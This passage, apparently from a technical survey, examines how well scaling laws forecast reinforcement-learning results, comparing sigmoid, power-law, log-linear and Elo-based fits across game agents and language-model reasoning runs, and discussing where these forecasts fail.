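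They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time. Almost every version had a ceiling within the 2-point margin, and they differed mainly in speed. Returning to the older loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. Allowing longer responses, however, raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and the larger Scout model reached 0.71.

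### Forecasting who would win

In games, average return is hard to extrapolate because it can jump when an agent discovers a valuable reward and barely change while the agent learns skills that will matter later. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) replaced it with *intrinsic performance*, the least computation needed to train an equally good agent. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, report that this measure followed power laws in model size and the amount of interaction with the environment, and that a longer horizon mainly multiplied the training required without changing the exponents. But intrinsic performance is itself an amount of computation, so it can't be used to predict how well an agent will play after a given amount of training.

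Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used a version of the Elo rating from chess. They tested every agent on the same 1,024 game instances and counted a win for whichever of two agents earned the higher return on an instance. The ratings then summarise these wins. An agent rated Δ points above another should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

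Researchers trained A2C on Starpilot, a Procgen game, and Craftax, where the agent explores levels and fights enemies. In Starpilot, the fitted law adds 241 points for every tenfold increase in computation, so an agent with ten times as much computation as its opponent should win about 80% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues fitted the laws to training runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations and tested them at 10 and 100 times the largest budget. A win-rate error of +11 points means an agent as good as forecast would beat the agent actually trained 61% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if the forecast were exact.

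| Game | Computation | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +5.8 points |
| Starpilot | 100 times | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11.3 points |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6.4 points |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11.4 points |

These forecasts are good for such a large extrapolation, and unlike Khatri and colleagues', they concern separate, larger runs. But both were too optimistic at 100 times the computation. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only 98 points, less than half of the 224 the law implies. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because Zheng and colleagues tried several model sizes at the smaller budget but only one at the larger.

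Straight-line fits to average return extrapolated much worse in both games, and in Craftax the line didn't fit even the smaller runs well. A different curve might have suited average return better. However, Elo shows only how an agent compares with the others in the tournament, so an Elo forecast could not have given the largest Craftax agent's benchmark score of 54.0%. The previous best score was 20.6%, achieved with 4 billion frames of experience, compared with 135 billion for the largest agent.

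The laws for choosing settings also worked well. At 10¹⁷ operations, the predicted batch size and learning rate gave an average return of 32.0 in Starpilot, compared with 32.3 for the best combination found. At 10¹⁸, the predicted model size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but neither error reduced performance much.

However, the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with computation. The larger of two models was better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents first learn to fight and then learn to enter a dungeon, which they can do without fighting. An agent that gives up one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model does better because it sees more data for the same computation. The agents' success rates at the two skills support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues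 left the results at 10¹⁴ out of their Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate because those results broke the trend, and they doubt that a single law holds for every environment.

### Same data, different ceilings

Two curves can fit the same data closely and still give very different forecasts. Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a power law to their longest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid's ceiling was 0.645, close to the roughly 0.65 where the run flattened out. The power law's ceiling was 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's unchanged.

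The sigmoid isn't always the better choice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a *log-linear* law, in which every doubling of computation adds the same number of points. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation.

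Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. For the copy trained on both subjects, the sigmoid's ceiling on AIME 2024 was 46.6%, and it had already reached 46.2%. The log-linear law predicted a gain of 6.6 points for every doubling. In the later steps, this copy's scores levelled off on most benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicted, while the copy trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

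Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model of how training shifts a language model between reasoning strategies. They proved that each law is a good approximation over a short enough stretch of training. This explains why both laws fit, but not which one will extrapolate better.

The fitted ceilings can be meaningless when a run ends before its results level off. Using the same coding benchmark scores for the copy trained on both subjects, Cheng and colleagues got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured computation in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. For the mathematics-only copy, the fitted ceiling was 100%, and the curve's midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours away.

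*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had the same problem. Most of its runs ended while performance was still rising, and only its 20-million-parameter model had enough data to determine a sigmoid curve. It found, however, that a model's loss after pretraining predicts its performance after extensive reinforcement learning, which could allow forecasts before that training begins. Chen and colleagues' work on coverage suggests such forecasts may be unreliable, because a lower loss doesn't always make good answers easier to find.

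### Failures that the curves miss

A sigmoid with a ceiling above its starting point never falls, so it can't predict a collapse. Khatri and colleagues' basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of GRPO did after 6,000. A curve fitted to the earlier, successful part of either run would have predicted further improvement or a plateau. Their forecasts that closely matched results were for stable recipes, and developers may not know whether a recipe is stable until they've run it for a long time. The share of responses cut off for being too long was a better warning sign. When it reached 10% to 15%, performance usually fell and didn't recover without intervention.

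Data preparation can also hide instability. Rybkin and colleagues smoothed each learning curve into one that never falls. This is reasonable for estimating when an agent first reaches a target, but it removes any later decline. For DeepMind Control, they excluded runs at a ratio of eight because network resets temporarily lowered the returns.

Khatri and colleagues usually began their fits after 1,500 GPU-hours because earlier progress often didn't follow the curve. In their longest stable run, the forecast ceiling was 0.645 with or without the early data. But if a run has made no progress yet, fitting a curve to it can't show whether it will improve later. After 40 steps of Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment, for example, no fitted curve could have distinguished Qwen2-7B, which later learned the task, from a model that never would.

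Finally, most of these tests use tasks very similar to those in training. Khatri and colleagues took their 1,000 validation problems from the same dataset as the training problems. With smaller batches, performance on these problems kept improving after scores on other benchmarks stopped rising. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's score on MATH500 from 75.5% to 87.4% but lowered its score on a test of software tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%. An accurate forecast of the MATH500 score would not have predicted the drop in the tool-use score.
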